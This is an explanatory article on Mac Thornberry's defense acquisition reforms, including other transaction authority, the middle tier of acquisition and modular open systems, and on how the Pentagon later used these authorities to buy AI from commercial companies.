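# Mac Thornberry's defense acquisition reforms and military AI

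## Why Thornberry wanted the Pentagon to buy technology faster

William M. "Mac" Thornberry is a Republican from the Texas Panhandle who served in the US House of Representatives from 1995 to 2021 and chaired its Armed Services Committee from January 2015 to January 2019. As chairman, he focused his reforms mainly on acquisition, the Pentagon's term for designing, buying, testing and maintaining equipment. He thought the process took so long that new weapons would be out of date when troops received them. Congress passed hundreds of changes to purchasing law in those years, some from his drafts and some from the Senate. The military has since used several of them to buy artificial intelligence from commercial companies.

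Thornberry's power over acquisition policy came from the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes spending, although separate appropriations laws provide the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes how the bill moves through Congress. The President submits a budget request, usually in February. The House and Senate armed services committees hold hearings on it, and each then drafts a bill and votes on amendments in a session called a markup. Subcommittee chairs draft the parts in their areas, and the full committee chairman drafts the rest, including acquisition policy, in the "chairman's mark". After each chamber passes its version, a conference made up mainly of members of the two committees merges them, and neither chamber can amend the result. A House chairman can therefore put almost any purchasing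 rule before Congress, but needs the Senate's agreement to make it law. For most of Thornberry's chairmanship, his Senate counterpart was John McCain, an Arizona Republican.

### How the Pentagon normally bought a weapon

In Thornberry's time, a new weapon went through three systems, according to a Congressional Research Service overview. First, the military set a requirement by establishing that it lacked some capability and that equipment, rather than new training or tactics, should fill the gap. Then planners had to fit the weapon into the budget request. Then came acquisition in the narrow sense, which had three decision points. Engineers began maturing the technology after Milestone A, full development began after Milestone B, and production and delivery to troops began after Milestone C. Most programs formally began at Milestone B, when a project became a program of record with its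 own approved line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan. At that point, officials also set the cost, schedule and performance goals they would judge it by. The Pentagon began replacing this system in November 2025, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Budgeting alone could take two years. At a January 2016 hearing that Thornberry chaired (House Armed Services Committee, *Acquisition Reform*, 2016), the Navy's head of purchasing, Sean Stackley, testified that a need arising that week had already missed the 2017 budget and might miss the 2018 one too. The Navy could ask to move money from another program, which took about half as long, but it first had to find something to cut, and it could not plan around a request that might fail. Lieutenant General Michael Williamson of the Army said that if a company invented a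 transmission that halved a truck's fuel use while the truck was still in development, he would need a year before he could spend money on fitting it.

### The argument

Thornberry made his case at length in a public conversation in March 2016, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Representative Mac Thornberry Discusses Defense Acquisition Reform Proposals* (2016). He said that technology was changing faster than ever and still speeding up, and that the country faced more threats, of more kinds, than before. If the next airplane or ship took another 20 years, he said, it would be obsolete when it arrived. He also said he was haunted by the history of some nations that had missed a major change in warfare, often while believing they were doing everything right, and had declined as a result.

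Thornberry also said at Brookings that major Pentagon programs took nine years on average from Milestone B to fielding, and that requirements, budgeting and contracting took another two or three years before that. In his opening statement at the January hearing, he had said eight to nine years, and that each of the three earlier steps could take two years or more. His estimate for those steps is therefore less certain, and he named no study for it at Brookings. His broad claim holds up well, though. In 2026, GAO put the average time for major programs to deliver a capability at more than 12 years, and rising. GAO may measure from a different starting point, so the difference between its figure and his should not be read as a trend.

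His third premise was that a service could not get money to build a prototype unless it had already written a program of record into its budget plan. The services therefore experimented little, and when they did try something new, they had already committed to the whole system. They were inventing while they built, so failures came late and were expensive. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, had brought up the Marine Corps' expeditionary fighting vehicle, an amphibious troop carrier that existed as a prototype in the late 1980s and was canceled by the Pentagon some two decades later. Williamson described a less obvious problem with the same rule. Better batteries would help nearly every device a soldier carries, but he found spending on them hard to defend because he could not trace the work to each program that would use them.

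Finally, companies were leaving the defense business. Thornberry said that firms had told him so. They disliked the paperwork and feared losing the rights to what they had developed with their own money. Much of the innovation was in technology companies that earned only a small part of their revenue from defense and could easily leave. Losing them worried him more than the shrinking number of shipyards and aircraft makers. Stackley had told the committee much the same, citing data rights and layers of oversight. Neither man said how many companies had left, so the evidence is their testimony, though both were well placed to hear the complaints.

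Thornberry therefore concluded that Congress should separate experiments from programs of record. Each service would get a small fund to design and test components early. He wanted Congress to expect many of them to fail. If every prototype succeeded, he told the Brookings Institution audience, "you're not really pushing very hard." Only technology that had already worked would go into a program of record. Weapons would also need open interfaces, so that a new sensor could replace an old one without building a new ship.

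Thornberry was explicit that the main aim was speed. Savings would be welcome, but the reform was "not primarily about saving money." On Thornberry's view, a failed prototype may be money well spent because it failed before anyone had ordered a thousand copies, though an auditor looking for savings would count it as a loss.

Artificial intelligence was only a small part of Thornberry's argument. When asked which technologies he had in mind, he mentioned directed energy, AI and robotics as elements of the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's effort to regain its edge over Russia and China. He declined to choose among them, saying nobody was smart enough to know which would matter. But he felt sure that the country would never succeed if it drove away the companies and people inventing new technology.

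### What critics said, and his replies

Thornberry said people usually rolled their eyes at another round of acquisition reform. His committee had called the process "broken" in its report on the fiscal 2007 bill, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress had legislated on it many times before and since. Thornberry acknowledged this history but faulted Congress for passing a bill every few years that added checks and oversight without asking what behavior the system rewarded or punished. In a March 2015 speech reported by Federal News Network, he gave the example of Congress worrying that some programs neglected corroding metal. The bureaucracy responded by requiring a corrosion prevention report from every program, including those that produced only software.

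That diagnosis is fair, but his reforms also involved a great deal of legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Reform in the FY2016-FY2018 National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs)* (2018) counts 247 acquisition provisions in three years, or about 82 a year, compared with 47 a year over the previous decade. Some repealed or simplified older rules, while others added reports, scorecards and panels.

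Michael O'Hanlon, who moderated the Brookings event, raised a harder objection about the Army, Navy and Air Force. He reminded Thornberry that Robert McNamara had strengthened the defense secretary's staff in the 1960s because each service was building whatever it liked. After a run of cost overruns in the early 1980s, Congress created an under secretary to supervise purchasing. The FY2016 NDAA moved much of that authority back to the services. The idea came from the Senate, and the House bill had asked only for reports on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Reform in House and Senate Passed Versions of the FY2016 NDAA* (2015). But by 2016 Thornberry was defending the change and wanted to give the services authority over joint programs as well, starting in 2019.

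The Obama administration objected in both years. In 2016 it opposed a Senate plan to break up the under secretary's office, in a statement included in the Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Reform in the House and Senate Versions of the FY2017 NDAA* (2016). The administration blamed past "explosive cost growth" on the services' optimistic estimates and immature technology, and argued that results had recently improved markedly under central supervision.

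According to Thornberry, former defense secretary Robert Gates had testified that the Pentagon hired thousands of people to oversee purchasing and got no better outcomes. Thornberry wanted it to work more like a company in which the divisions build the products and head office controls the budget. The secretary would set cost and schedule targets at the start of each program and replace managers who could not meet them. This partly addresses the worry about optimism, since the people who want the weapon would no longer set its price alone. But it needs a secretary who is willing to fire people, as Thornberry acknowledged. He offered Gates's judgment and the administration pointed to its data, but the exchange did not settle whether central oversight had improved results.

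Others blamed the budget, because automatic spending cuts and stopgap funding laws had disrupted Pentagon planning for years. At the January hearing, Representative Randy Forbes complained that witnesses kept asking for a stable budget when he wanted specific proposals. Thornberry agreed almost entirely about the budget, and said at Brookings that the "whole budgeting mess" had aggravated every problem he described. But he denied that this was a reason to leave the other problems alone. That seems right, but it limited what he could promise, since his committee did not control appropriations and a faster purchasing rule is of little use to an office whose money has not arrived.

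Congress also had its own reasons for restricting how the Pentagon spent money. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Representative Jeff Miller asked why lawmakers had tied funds so tightly to specific purposes. Stackley recalled the "M account", a flexible reserve that disappeared some 20 to 25 years earlier after Congress came to dislike how the Pentagon managed it. Richard Lombardi of the Air Force added that lawmakers had feared the services would use early prototyping money to launch whole programs. Miller thought most members would accept risk but said they had difficulty telling it from waste. Thornberry responded by keeping the new funds small and writing the oversight into the bill.

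At Brookings, a consultant named Charles McLaughlin said that quick work on components and slow work on ships and aircraft need different processes, incentives and people, and asked whether the two would clash inside one system. Thornberry replied that some people had urged him from the start to give up on the normal system and build a way around it. He was not ready to abandon the system that got a rifle to a soldier in Afghanistan, though he allowed that Congress might have to scrap it if his reforms failed. The Senate was more willing to create alternatives, including the "middle tier" pathway for fast prototyping.

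### From draft bills to law

In 2013 Howard "Buck" McKeon, Thornberry's predecessor as chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, put him in charge of a long-term effort to reform defense acquisition. That October the committee held a hearing on what 25 years of earlier attempts had achieved. As chairman, Thornberry published a bill each spring as a discussion draft, collected comments from industry and the Pentagon, and then worked the revised text into the NDAA.

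The 2016 draft came out about six weeks before the committee's markup. When a Boeing employee asked how anyone would know that an "open" connection was really open, Thornberry answered that a statute could not set technical standards and invited her to suggest better wording. He was less patient with people who were only protecting their own interests.

The dates of the drafts through 2018 come from the House Armed Services Committee's *FY 2019 Reform Efforts*, a page that collects his bills.

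| Date | Proposal | Main subjects | NDAA it was meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | H.R. 1597, with Adam Smith | Purchasing staff, written strategies, fewer reports | FY2016 |
| March 2016 | H.R. 4741 | Prototypes, open connections, cost targets, intellectual property | FY2017 |
| May 2017 | H.R. 2511 | Online marketplaces, audits, services | FY2018 |
| 2018 | Two bills | Pace of acquisition reform, Pentagon bureaucracy | FY2019 |
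| May 2019 | Two bills, as ranking member | Enforcing earlier reforms, small businesses | FY2020 |

The drafts could change substantially before becoming law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Defense Acquisition Streamlining and Transparency Act* (2017), the third of these drafts, would have required the Defense Department to set up a program for buying commercial products through online marketplaces. The final FY2018 NDAA assigned contracting with the marketplaces to the General Services Administration, the government's general purchasing agency.

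Thornberry preferred to reform defense acquisition in steps. His rule in 2015 was "first do no harm," and he said anyone who called that year's bill insufficient would be "exactly right." The Congressional Research Service contrasted the House bill, which asked for more studies to guide later changes, with a Senate bill that tried to do much more at once.

The Section 809 Panel, named for the section of the FY2016 NDAA that created it, was one of the Senate's contributions to that law. The House bill had no equivalent, though Thornberry might well have proposed such a commission himself. The panel was independent and had two years to review defense purchasing regulations and recommend changes to them and to the laws behind them. One of Thornberry's 2019 bills adopted its advice on redesigning the training and certification of purchasing staff.

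By then Democrats held the House, Smith was chairman, and Thornberry was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Defense News' *3 takeaways from Thornberry's 2020 DoD reform agenda* credited him with steering more than 60 acquisition reforms into law, far fewer than the 247 provisions in the FY2016 to FY2018 acts. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is a reason not to credit him with all of that legislation.

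The Pentagon now had many of the powers Thornberry had wanted for it, but he thought it was too slow to use them. So he proposed withholding some of its funds until it made progress on rapid prototyping, open designs and the management of intellectual property. "None of this is revolutionary," he told reporters. He retired in January 2021, and Congress named the FY2021 NDAA after him.

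## Other transactions: agreements outside the standard purchasing rules

The Pentagon used "other transactions" rather than ordinary government contracts for its agreements with four leading AI companies in the summer of 2025. Congress first let the Pentagon use this kind of agreement in 1989 and made that authority permanent for military prototypes in 2015, Thornberry's first year as chairman.

An other transaction is a legally binding agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement, so most federal purchasing rules do not apply to it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation supplies many of the terms of a standard contract. With an other transaction, officials and companies start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate the terms themselves, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

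The government can end a standard contract whenever it chooses, but the company generally cannot. Some other transaction agreements let the company end the work too. A standard contract for a noncommercial product may also require the company to follow the federal cost accounting standards, which govern how it calculates and categorizes its costs. Officials running a competition for a standard contract can say little to the bidders directly, whereas the government and the company can draft the description of the work together under an other transaction.

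### What Congress changed in 2015

At first the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, was the only part of the Pentagon that could use other transactions. Section 845 of the FY1994 NDAA and its later amendments temporarily extended them to prototypes and to the rest of the Pentagon. Section 815 of the FY2016 NDAA repealed section 845 and wrote a permanent version into title 10, the part of federal law that covers the armed forces.

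The House and Senate bills both proposed making other transaction authority permanent. Wifcon's *Amendments to other transaction authority*, a page on a federal contracting website, reprints the law with each committee's explanation. Section 853 of the House bill came from Thornberry's committee, which thought permanence would give the Pentagon more confidence to experiment and noted that the Air Force hoped to rely heavily on other transactions for information technology. Section 804 of the Senate bill also clarified how a successful prototype could lead to production and spared innovative small firms from having to share the cost. In conference, the House accepted the Senate's provision with some changes. Thornberry's committee therefore shares the credit for permanence, but the production language seems to owe more to the Senate.

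Section 815 let the Pentagon use an other transaction for a prototype if the project met any one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor takes a significant part in it.
- All the significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- The participants outside the federal government pay at least a third of the total cost.
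- The agency's senior procurement executive, its top purchasing official, finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

A nontraditional defense contractor is a firm that has not, for at least a year, done Pentagon work subject to the full cost accounting standards. Firms of any size can qualify. GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional, although it received $1.7 billion through these agreements in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. A traditional weapons maker can lead a project, provided a nontraditional firm has a significant role.

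Larger projects needed higher approval. Above $50 million, the senior procurement executive had to find in writing that the project met one of the four conditions and that using the authority was essential to its success. Above $250 million, the under secretary in charge of acquisition had to find that using the authority was essential to "critical national security objectives" and give Congress's defense committees 30 days' notice. Neither official could delegate the decision. The directors of DARPA and the Missile Defense Agency could approve their own agencies' projects between $50 million and $250 million.

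The most valuable clause for a commercial company covered follow-on production. The Pentagon could award production to the makers of a prototype without a new competition, using either a new other transaction or a standard contract. It could do this only if it had chosen them competitively for the prototype, the prototype agreement provided for a production award, and they had completed the prototype successfully. Without such a clause, a start-up could prove that its product worked and then lose the production order to a larger rival.

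### A $150 million AI prototype under the 2015 rules

Suppose that in 2016 the Army wanted software to pick out vehicles in drone footage and expected to pay $150 million for a prototype. The lead contractor would be a commercial AI company that had done no Pentagon work under the full cost accounting standards in the past year.

The company would count as a nontraditional defense contractor, so its participation would satisfy the law and it would not have to contribute money. If it had lost that status and no other firm on the project had it, the usual alternative would have been cost sharing. The Army would still have paid $150 million, and the company and its partners would have had to add $75 million, a third of the new total.

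At $150 million, the project would need a written finding from the Army's senior procurement executive, but no notice to Congress. The Army would have to hold a competition "to the maximum extent practicable". Holding a real one would be wise, because the Army could skip competition for production later only if it had competed this agreement and mentioned follow-on production in it.

Agreements worth more than $5 million normally had to include a clause letting GAO examine the company's records. But the law exempted any firm that had not signed another agreement in the previous year giving the government audit access. A company new to government work could well qualify, and the Army could then spend the whole $150 million without giving GAO access to the company's records.

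Once the software had passed its tests and the company had done everything the agreement required, the Army could order production directly. The 2015 text set approval levels for the prototype but none specifically for production, even if the production order was many times larger.

### How the limits rose

Congress loosened these rules in the FY2018 NDAA. Section 864 doubled the approval thresholds and applied them to each transaction instead of each project. It also allowed the private third of the cost to come from any non-federal source. Another section let nonprofit research institutions fill the role of the nontraditional contractor. Section 867 required the secretary of defense to establish a preference for other transactions in science, technology and prototyping programs, but let the secretary decide when to apply it.

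The authority is now section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The table compares the 2015 law with the current text.

| Decision | 2015 law | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype needing no special finding | Up to $50 million | Up to $100 million |
| Prototype needing a written finding | Over $50 million, by the senior procurement executive | Over $100 million, by the head of the contracting activity |
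| Prototype also needing 30 days' notice to Congress | Over $250 million, approved by the under secretary | Over $500 million, approved by the senior procurement executive |
| Follow-on production | No separate threshold | Over $100 million, a senior official's written finding and notice to Congress at the time |

The directors of DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit can now approve their own agencies' prototypes at both levels. The $150 million project in the example would still need a written finding, but from a lower-ranking official. If its production order exceeded $100 million, the order would get more scrutiny than in 2015.

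### Oracle's protest

In 2018 the software company Oracle challenged a follow-on award that had grown out of a small prototype. Oracle took the case to GAO, which rules on disputes over government contracts (*Oracle America, Inc*, 2018). GAO does not normally review the award of other transactions, but it will consider whether an agency had the authority to use one.

After an accident damaged some of its servers in January 2017, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, wanted to move its old software to a commercial cloud. It turned to Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), the Pentagon's new office in Silicon Valley. DIUx posted a notice on its website for 12 days that March and received 21 short proposals, none of them from Oracle. In May the Army, which handled the contracting, gave REAN Cloud a $2.4 million agreement to move up to six applications. In August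 the Army added the migration of "enclaves", a larger task than moving single applications, and raised the agreement's value to about $9 million.

The following February, with the enclave work unfinished, the Army gave REAN Cloud a follow-on production agreement worth up to $950 million that other parts of the Pentagon could also use. The public notice mistakenly listed the value as $950,000. Oracle protested, and within weeks the Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million and limited the work to Transportation Command.

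GAO still ruled for Oracle in May 2018, on two grounds. First, the prototype agreement did not mention follow-on production. The Army pointed out that DIUx's general announcement had advertised "possible follow-on production", but GAO held that the announcement was not itself a transaction. Second, REAN Cloud had not completed the prototype. The Army argued that the company had finished the parts going into production, but GAO held that the law required completion of the whole project, including the enclaves the Army had added. GAO recommended that the Army terminate the agreement. If the Army still needed cloud services, it could hold a competition, properly justify doing without one, or check whether its other transaction authority allowed a new award.

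GAO rejected Oracle's argument that moving software to a commercial cloud was not a prototype, and that part of the decision matters more for AI. GAO accepted the Pentagon's broader definition, which included pilots and new military uses of commercial technology. Congress wrote similar language into the law in 2022. An AI company can therefore supply a prototype by adapting a model it already sells.

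The ruling was narrow. The Army could have avoided the first problem by adding a sentence to the agreement, and the second by waiting or by leaving the enclaves out. The law did not limit the size of an order relative to its prototype, so GAO did not rule that a $9 million prototype was too small to justify a $950 million order.

Congress has since made follow-on awards easier. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a September 2026 copy of the law, lists the amendments by year. In August 2018 Congress allowed production of one successful prototype from a consortium, a group of firms working under a shared agreement, even if the group's other projects were unfinished. In 2022 it allowed follow-on awards even when the request for proposals had not mentioned them. A 2024 amendment permits separate production awards, and the prototype agreement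 may no longer have to provide for them. Leaving out that provision was the Army's first mistake. The participants must still have completed the prototype.

### The case for more oversight, and the reply

The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through other transactions for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's 2025 review. About $16 billion of the 2024 total was for prototypes and $2 billion for production.

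The Pentagon does not know how many of those prototypes led to production. It tracks production awards that are themselves other transactions, but has no reliable way to find the standard contracts that follow a prototype. When it counted those contracts by hand for its fiscal 2023 report to Congress, it listed 48, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts.

It is also hard to tell whether the money reaches new companies. About 94 percent of the spending in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went through agreements recorded as having significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. That figure is poor evidence that other transactions have broadened the supplier base, because one such contractor with a significant role is enough for an agreement to count, and the Pentagon cannot say how much those contractors received. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and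 Raytheon were all among the ten largest recipients, as were four organizations that manage consortia and pass most of the money on to members.

The follow-on rule adds to the worry, because the only competition may take place while the project is small. REAN Cloud's rivals had 12 days to respond to a notice that initially led to a $2.4 million award. The 2015 law's audit exemption is still in force and covers companies whose costs the government has had the least chance to inspect. One official who had signed a production agreement told GAO that the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract, with more information about the company's costs.

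Thornberry's argument in reply is that paperwork and the fear of losing rights drive such companies away. Firms have also complained to GAO about slow awards and about having to build an accounting system that only the government requires. Two Army programs offer some support for this. When they moved from other transactions to standard contracts, their nontraditional suppliers struggled with the cost rules. In one program, the lead contractor solved the problem by buying the supplier. In the other, the lead contractor helped the suppliers comply, which added two to three months.

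This is a good argument for exempting a software start-up, but a much weaker one for exempting Lockheed Martin, which already has the accounting systems. Pentagon officials made much the same distinction to GAO, and they preferred standard contracts for producing complex weapons. Of 18 weapon programs GAO studied, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts without using the follow-on rule, and only two planned to use it. GAO did not choose the 18 to represent all programs, so the proportions may not hold for other programs.

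Other transactions may not always deliver the faster buying that Thornberry argued for. Most of the officials GAO interviewed thought other transactions had saved time, but the awards took from one to 16 months. The Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always faster, because negotiating every term can take longer than accepting standard ones.

### The 2025 order and the AI agreements

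In March 2025 the defense secretary made other transactions the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. In April President Trump signed an executive order directing the Pentagon to prefer them in its acquisitions generally. The order was much broader than the 2017 preference, which covered only science, technology and prototyping. But an executive order cannot waive the conditions in section 4022, so the Pentagon can still use other transactions for production only after a successful prototype. A bill called the FoRGED Act proposed removing that restriction for some technologies, but the restriction was still in the law in September 2026.

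The order's effect on spending is not yet clear. GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), a market analysis, found that defense spending through these agreements was steady over the three years, but only about the last six months came after the order. A shortage of officials able to write the agreements may also limit their use. One part of the Pentagon told GAO that it had turned down some requests for production agreements because it lacked experienced staff.

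The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025. DefenseScoop reported that it was a $200 million prototype other transaction. In July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling, for AI agents that could carry out military and office tasks.

CDAO called these "contract awards". Google's *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract to accelerate AI* (Jim Kelly, 2025) and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) also used the word "contract". Anthropic more precisely described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded other transactions with $200 million ceilings to four leading AI companies. It does not name them,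 but they are almost certainly the same companies, which means that Google and xAI also received other transactions.

If the Pentagon expected to spend up to the ceiling, each agreement would have needed a written finding but no advance notice to Congress. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the $500 million threshold applies to each transaction separately. The Pentagon can also spend less than the ceiling. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as running until June 2027 with a potential value of just under $2 million. It also lists the award as openly competed, which would help OpenAI qualify for production without another competition.

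Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, criticized the projects in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Khlaaf said the projects needed testing and risk assessment because CDAO meant them for critical national security problems, though some experimental work might not need either. Military and safety-critical systems had always required independent checks of a company's claims. A product labeled a prototype can still do harm, particularly when it is already in wide commercial use and could spread quickly through the military.

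Awards in 2026 stretched the idea of a prototype further. *Agile Defense Lands $100M OTA for Workforce AI Tool* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Agile Defense won a $100 million agreement in July to place engineers and trainers inside the commands that defend North America, where they would teach staff to use AI systems. In September, CDAO made an agreement worth up to $100 million in its first year with Red Cell Partners, a firm that builds and funds start-ups. *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Red Cell will cover the upfront costs, and its companies will earn a share of whatever their AI products save the Pentagon. In both cases, the experiment is largely in how a company delivers its services or gets paid. The law now allows this because its definition of a prototype project includes a business process. Agile Defense's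 award is exactly at the $100 million limit, above which it would have needed a special finding.

### Who decides how the military may use the AI

The parties negotiate the terms of an other transaction case by case, so two companies selling similar models can agree to different terms. The law does not specify which military uses of its product an AI company may forbid. When Anthropic announced its agreement, it cited its "strict usage policies" as one reason its Claude models suited national security work.

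By early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were openly disputing restrictions on the use of Claude, particularly for some kinds of surveillance and warfare. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reported the apparent cancellation of Anthropic's federal contracts at the end of February. OpenAI reached an agreement the same day, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", a layered set of safeguards. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the dispute was still going on in October.

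None of these accounts blames the dispute on the use of an other transaction. A standard contract might not have prevented it, since the government often buys commercial software under licenses that can also limit use. Case-by-case negotiation did, however, leave the Pentagon and each company to settle those limits without a common rule from Congress.

The Senate bill that Vincent describes, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would set some common rules about safety and security, but not about permitted uses. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours, and worrying behavior by a model within a week of finding it material.

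## Rapid prototyping and weapons designed in replaceable parts

The Pentagon can use an other transaction in almost any kind of program. In 2015 and 2016, Congress also changed the programs themselves through three measures that people often confuse. The middle tier of acquisition is a faster way to build or buy a whole system. Thornberry's prototype projects let each service test components with small sums of money. The modular open systems approach requires weapons to have open connections so that the military can replace one part without redesigning the rest.

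| Measure | Law | Origin | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle tier of acquisition | FY2016 NDAA, section 804 | Senate | Five years from an approved requirement |
| Component prototypes | FY2017 NDAA, section 806 | House | Two years and $10 million, or $50 million with approval |
| Modular open systems approach | FY2017 NDAA, section 805 | House | Major programs passing Milestone A or B after January 1, 2019 |

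### The Senate's middle tier

The Senate Armed Services Committee saw a gap between urgent purchases, which took six months to two years, and traditional programs, which took much longer than five years. Wifcon's *Middle tier of acquisition for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding* reproduces the committee's explanation and the text of the law. The House bill had nothing similar, and Thornberry's side accepted the Senate's middle tier in conference.

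The middle tier has two pathways, and on both the military has six months to approve a requirement. Rapid prototyping is for new technology. Within five years of approval, a program should field a prototype that works in a realistic military setting and leaves troops with something they can use. Rapid fielding is for proven technology that needs little more development. Production should begin within six months of approval, and delivery should finish within five years.

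Section 804 also let these programs skip much of the usual review. It exempted them from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the Pentagon's process for vetting requirements, and from the Pentagon's main acquisition directive, except where new guidance required compliance. The guidance could also let a program manager report to the service's top purchasing official without review or approval by anyone in between.

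The FY2017 NDAA went further by taking middle-tier programs out of the legal definition of a major defense acquisition program, whatever their cost. This was another Senate idea that the House accepted, according to Wifcon's *Revisions to Definition of Major Defense Acquisition Program*.

### Thornberry's small prototypes

The small prototyping funds in Thornberry's 2016 bill dealt with an earlier delay, the wait for a budget line. When Jim Thompson, a retired Navy purchasing official, asked at the Brookings Institution whether the funds were an extension of the middle tier, Thornberry said they were separate. The Pentagon already had various rapid authorities, but officials needed somebody's permission to use them. He wanted prototyping to be part of each service's regular process, with the service's own money. He recalled the limit as $5 million per project, with a cap of $25 million. He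 also said he hoped these projects would attract smaller companies, which could build a component but not a whole ship.

The final law was more generous, allowing a project to cost up to $10 million, or up to $50 million if the secretary of the service approved and notified Congress. Projects had to finish within two years, a limit the Senate had shortened. Longer or larger projects had to use the middle tier, according to Wifcon's *Development, Prototyping, and Deployment of Weapon System Components or Technology*. The two measures therefore complemented each other, although they came from different chambers.

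Section 806 also changed how the services could request money for these prototypes. The budget would list them separately from programs of record, and a service could justify them with a general description of the technology. It could request funds for image recognition, for example, without first naming the weapon that would use it. As with other transaction agreements, the service could order production of a successful prototype without a new competition. It could also move up to $50 million of unspent procurement money into early production while it waited for the regular budget, but only if an appropriations act had allowed this in advance. In return, each service had to have an oversight board and report to Congress twice a year.

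Another part of section 806 came closer to Thornberry's main argument. In a major program starting after January 1, 2019, the official in charge could allow new technology development only if highly confident that it would not delay fielding. Otherwise, the service had to mature the technology separately. But the rule did not cover the middle tier, which the same year's law had removed from the category of major programs.

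### Open connections and who owns the parts

Section 805 required major programs to use a modular open systems approach "to the maximum extent practicable". According to Wifcon's *Modular Open System Approach in Development of Major Weapon Systems*, the law divides a weapon into a platform, such as an aircraft, and major components, which can be hardware or software. The connections between them must follow widely supported standards where suitable ones exist, and someone must verify compliance. Before Milestone B, the official in charge must confirm in writing that the government has arranged for the necessary rights to the connections, or that an open design is not practicable.

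In a hypothetical case, an Army drone carries software from Company A that finds vehicles in video. The drone is the platform and the software is a component. The specification for the connection between them covers the video format, the computing power available and how the software reports what it finds. Two years later, Company B has a better AI model. If the Army can give Company B the specification, the company can build its software to fit, and the Army can test and install it without buying a new drone. If only the drone's manufacturer knows how the connection works, the Army has to go through the manufacturer to replace the software.

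Even if Company B's model fit the open connection perfectly, it might make different mistakes from the model it replaced, so the Army would have to test again and retrain the operators. A model that needed a second camera or a faster processor might not fit at all.

Under Thornberry's ownership rule, whoever paid for a component owned it, and if a company and the government both paid, they had to negotiate. The interface had to be open in every case. When a reporter asked what would make the Pentagon willing to negotiate, Thornberry said that companies would otherwise refuse to work with it.

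Section 809 largely followed this rule, although it deals with rights to technical data rather than ownership. The enacted text, in Congress' *Modular Open System Approach in Development of Major Weapon Systems*, is firmest about the connections. The government normally gets "government purpose rights" to data about a major interface, which let it share the data with other contractors for government work. This applies even when a company paid for all the development, but the Pentagon must then negotiate fair compensation. In the example, Company A could keep its model private, but the Army could show Company B how to connect a rival model.

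The FY2021 NDAA extended the open-design requirement to all other acquisition programs, including the middle tier. By 2026, 13 of 19 major programs and 16 of 23 middle-tier programs told GAO that they expected to meet the standard for open design. These figures are self-reported, and some programs described problems. One helicopter program was trying to follow a design standard that the Army was still writing.

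### How the timetables compare

GAO found that 43 major programs had taken an average of 11 years from program start to initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 that had not reached that point were expected to take more than 12 years. A middle-tier program that used all the time allowed would take five and a half years, including six months for the requirement.

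A rapid prototype has to leave troops with something usable, but the system may still need years of development before the military can order it in quantity. The Air Force began replacing the engines of its B-52 bombers through the middle tier and moved the project to the major pathway in December 2023. It now expects the first capability 14 years after the project began.

### What happened to the middle tier

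The Pentagon was slow to set up the middle tier. Guidance for it was due by April 2016. In late 2017, House and Senate negotiators called the Pentagon "delinquent" and demanded a briefing, according to Wifcon's *Middle Tier of Acquisition for Rapid Prototype and Rapid Fielding*.

Thornberry was still complaining in 2019, when a fact sheet for his bill from Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee said the Pentagon had not yet put "an effective policy" in place for rapid prototyping and fielding. His plan to withhold money applied to those same programs, even though he wanted to speed them up. The fact sheet also called the pathway "a key early reform" in a summary of Thornberry's unfinished work, which may help explain why people credit him with it.

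The Pentagon issued its formal instruction for the middle-tier pathway on December 30, 2019, but GAO's data show that the services already had middle-tier programs in 2018. By 2026 the Pentagon planned to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 most expensive of these programs. The total had risen mainly because more large programs were using the pathway. Costs fell by about 1 percent in the 16 programs that GAO had also reviewed a year earlier, so cost growth within programs does not seem to be the main problem.

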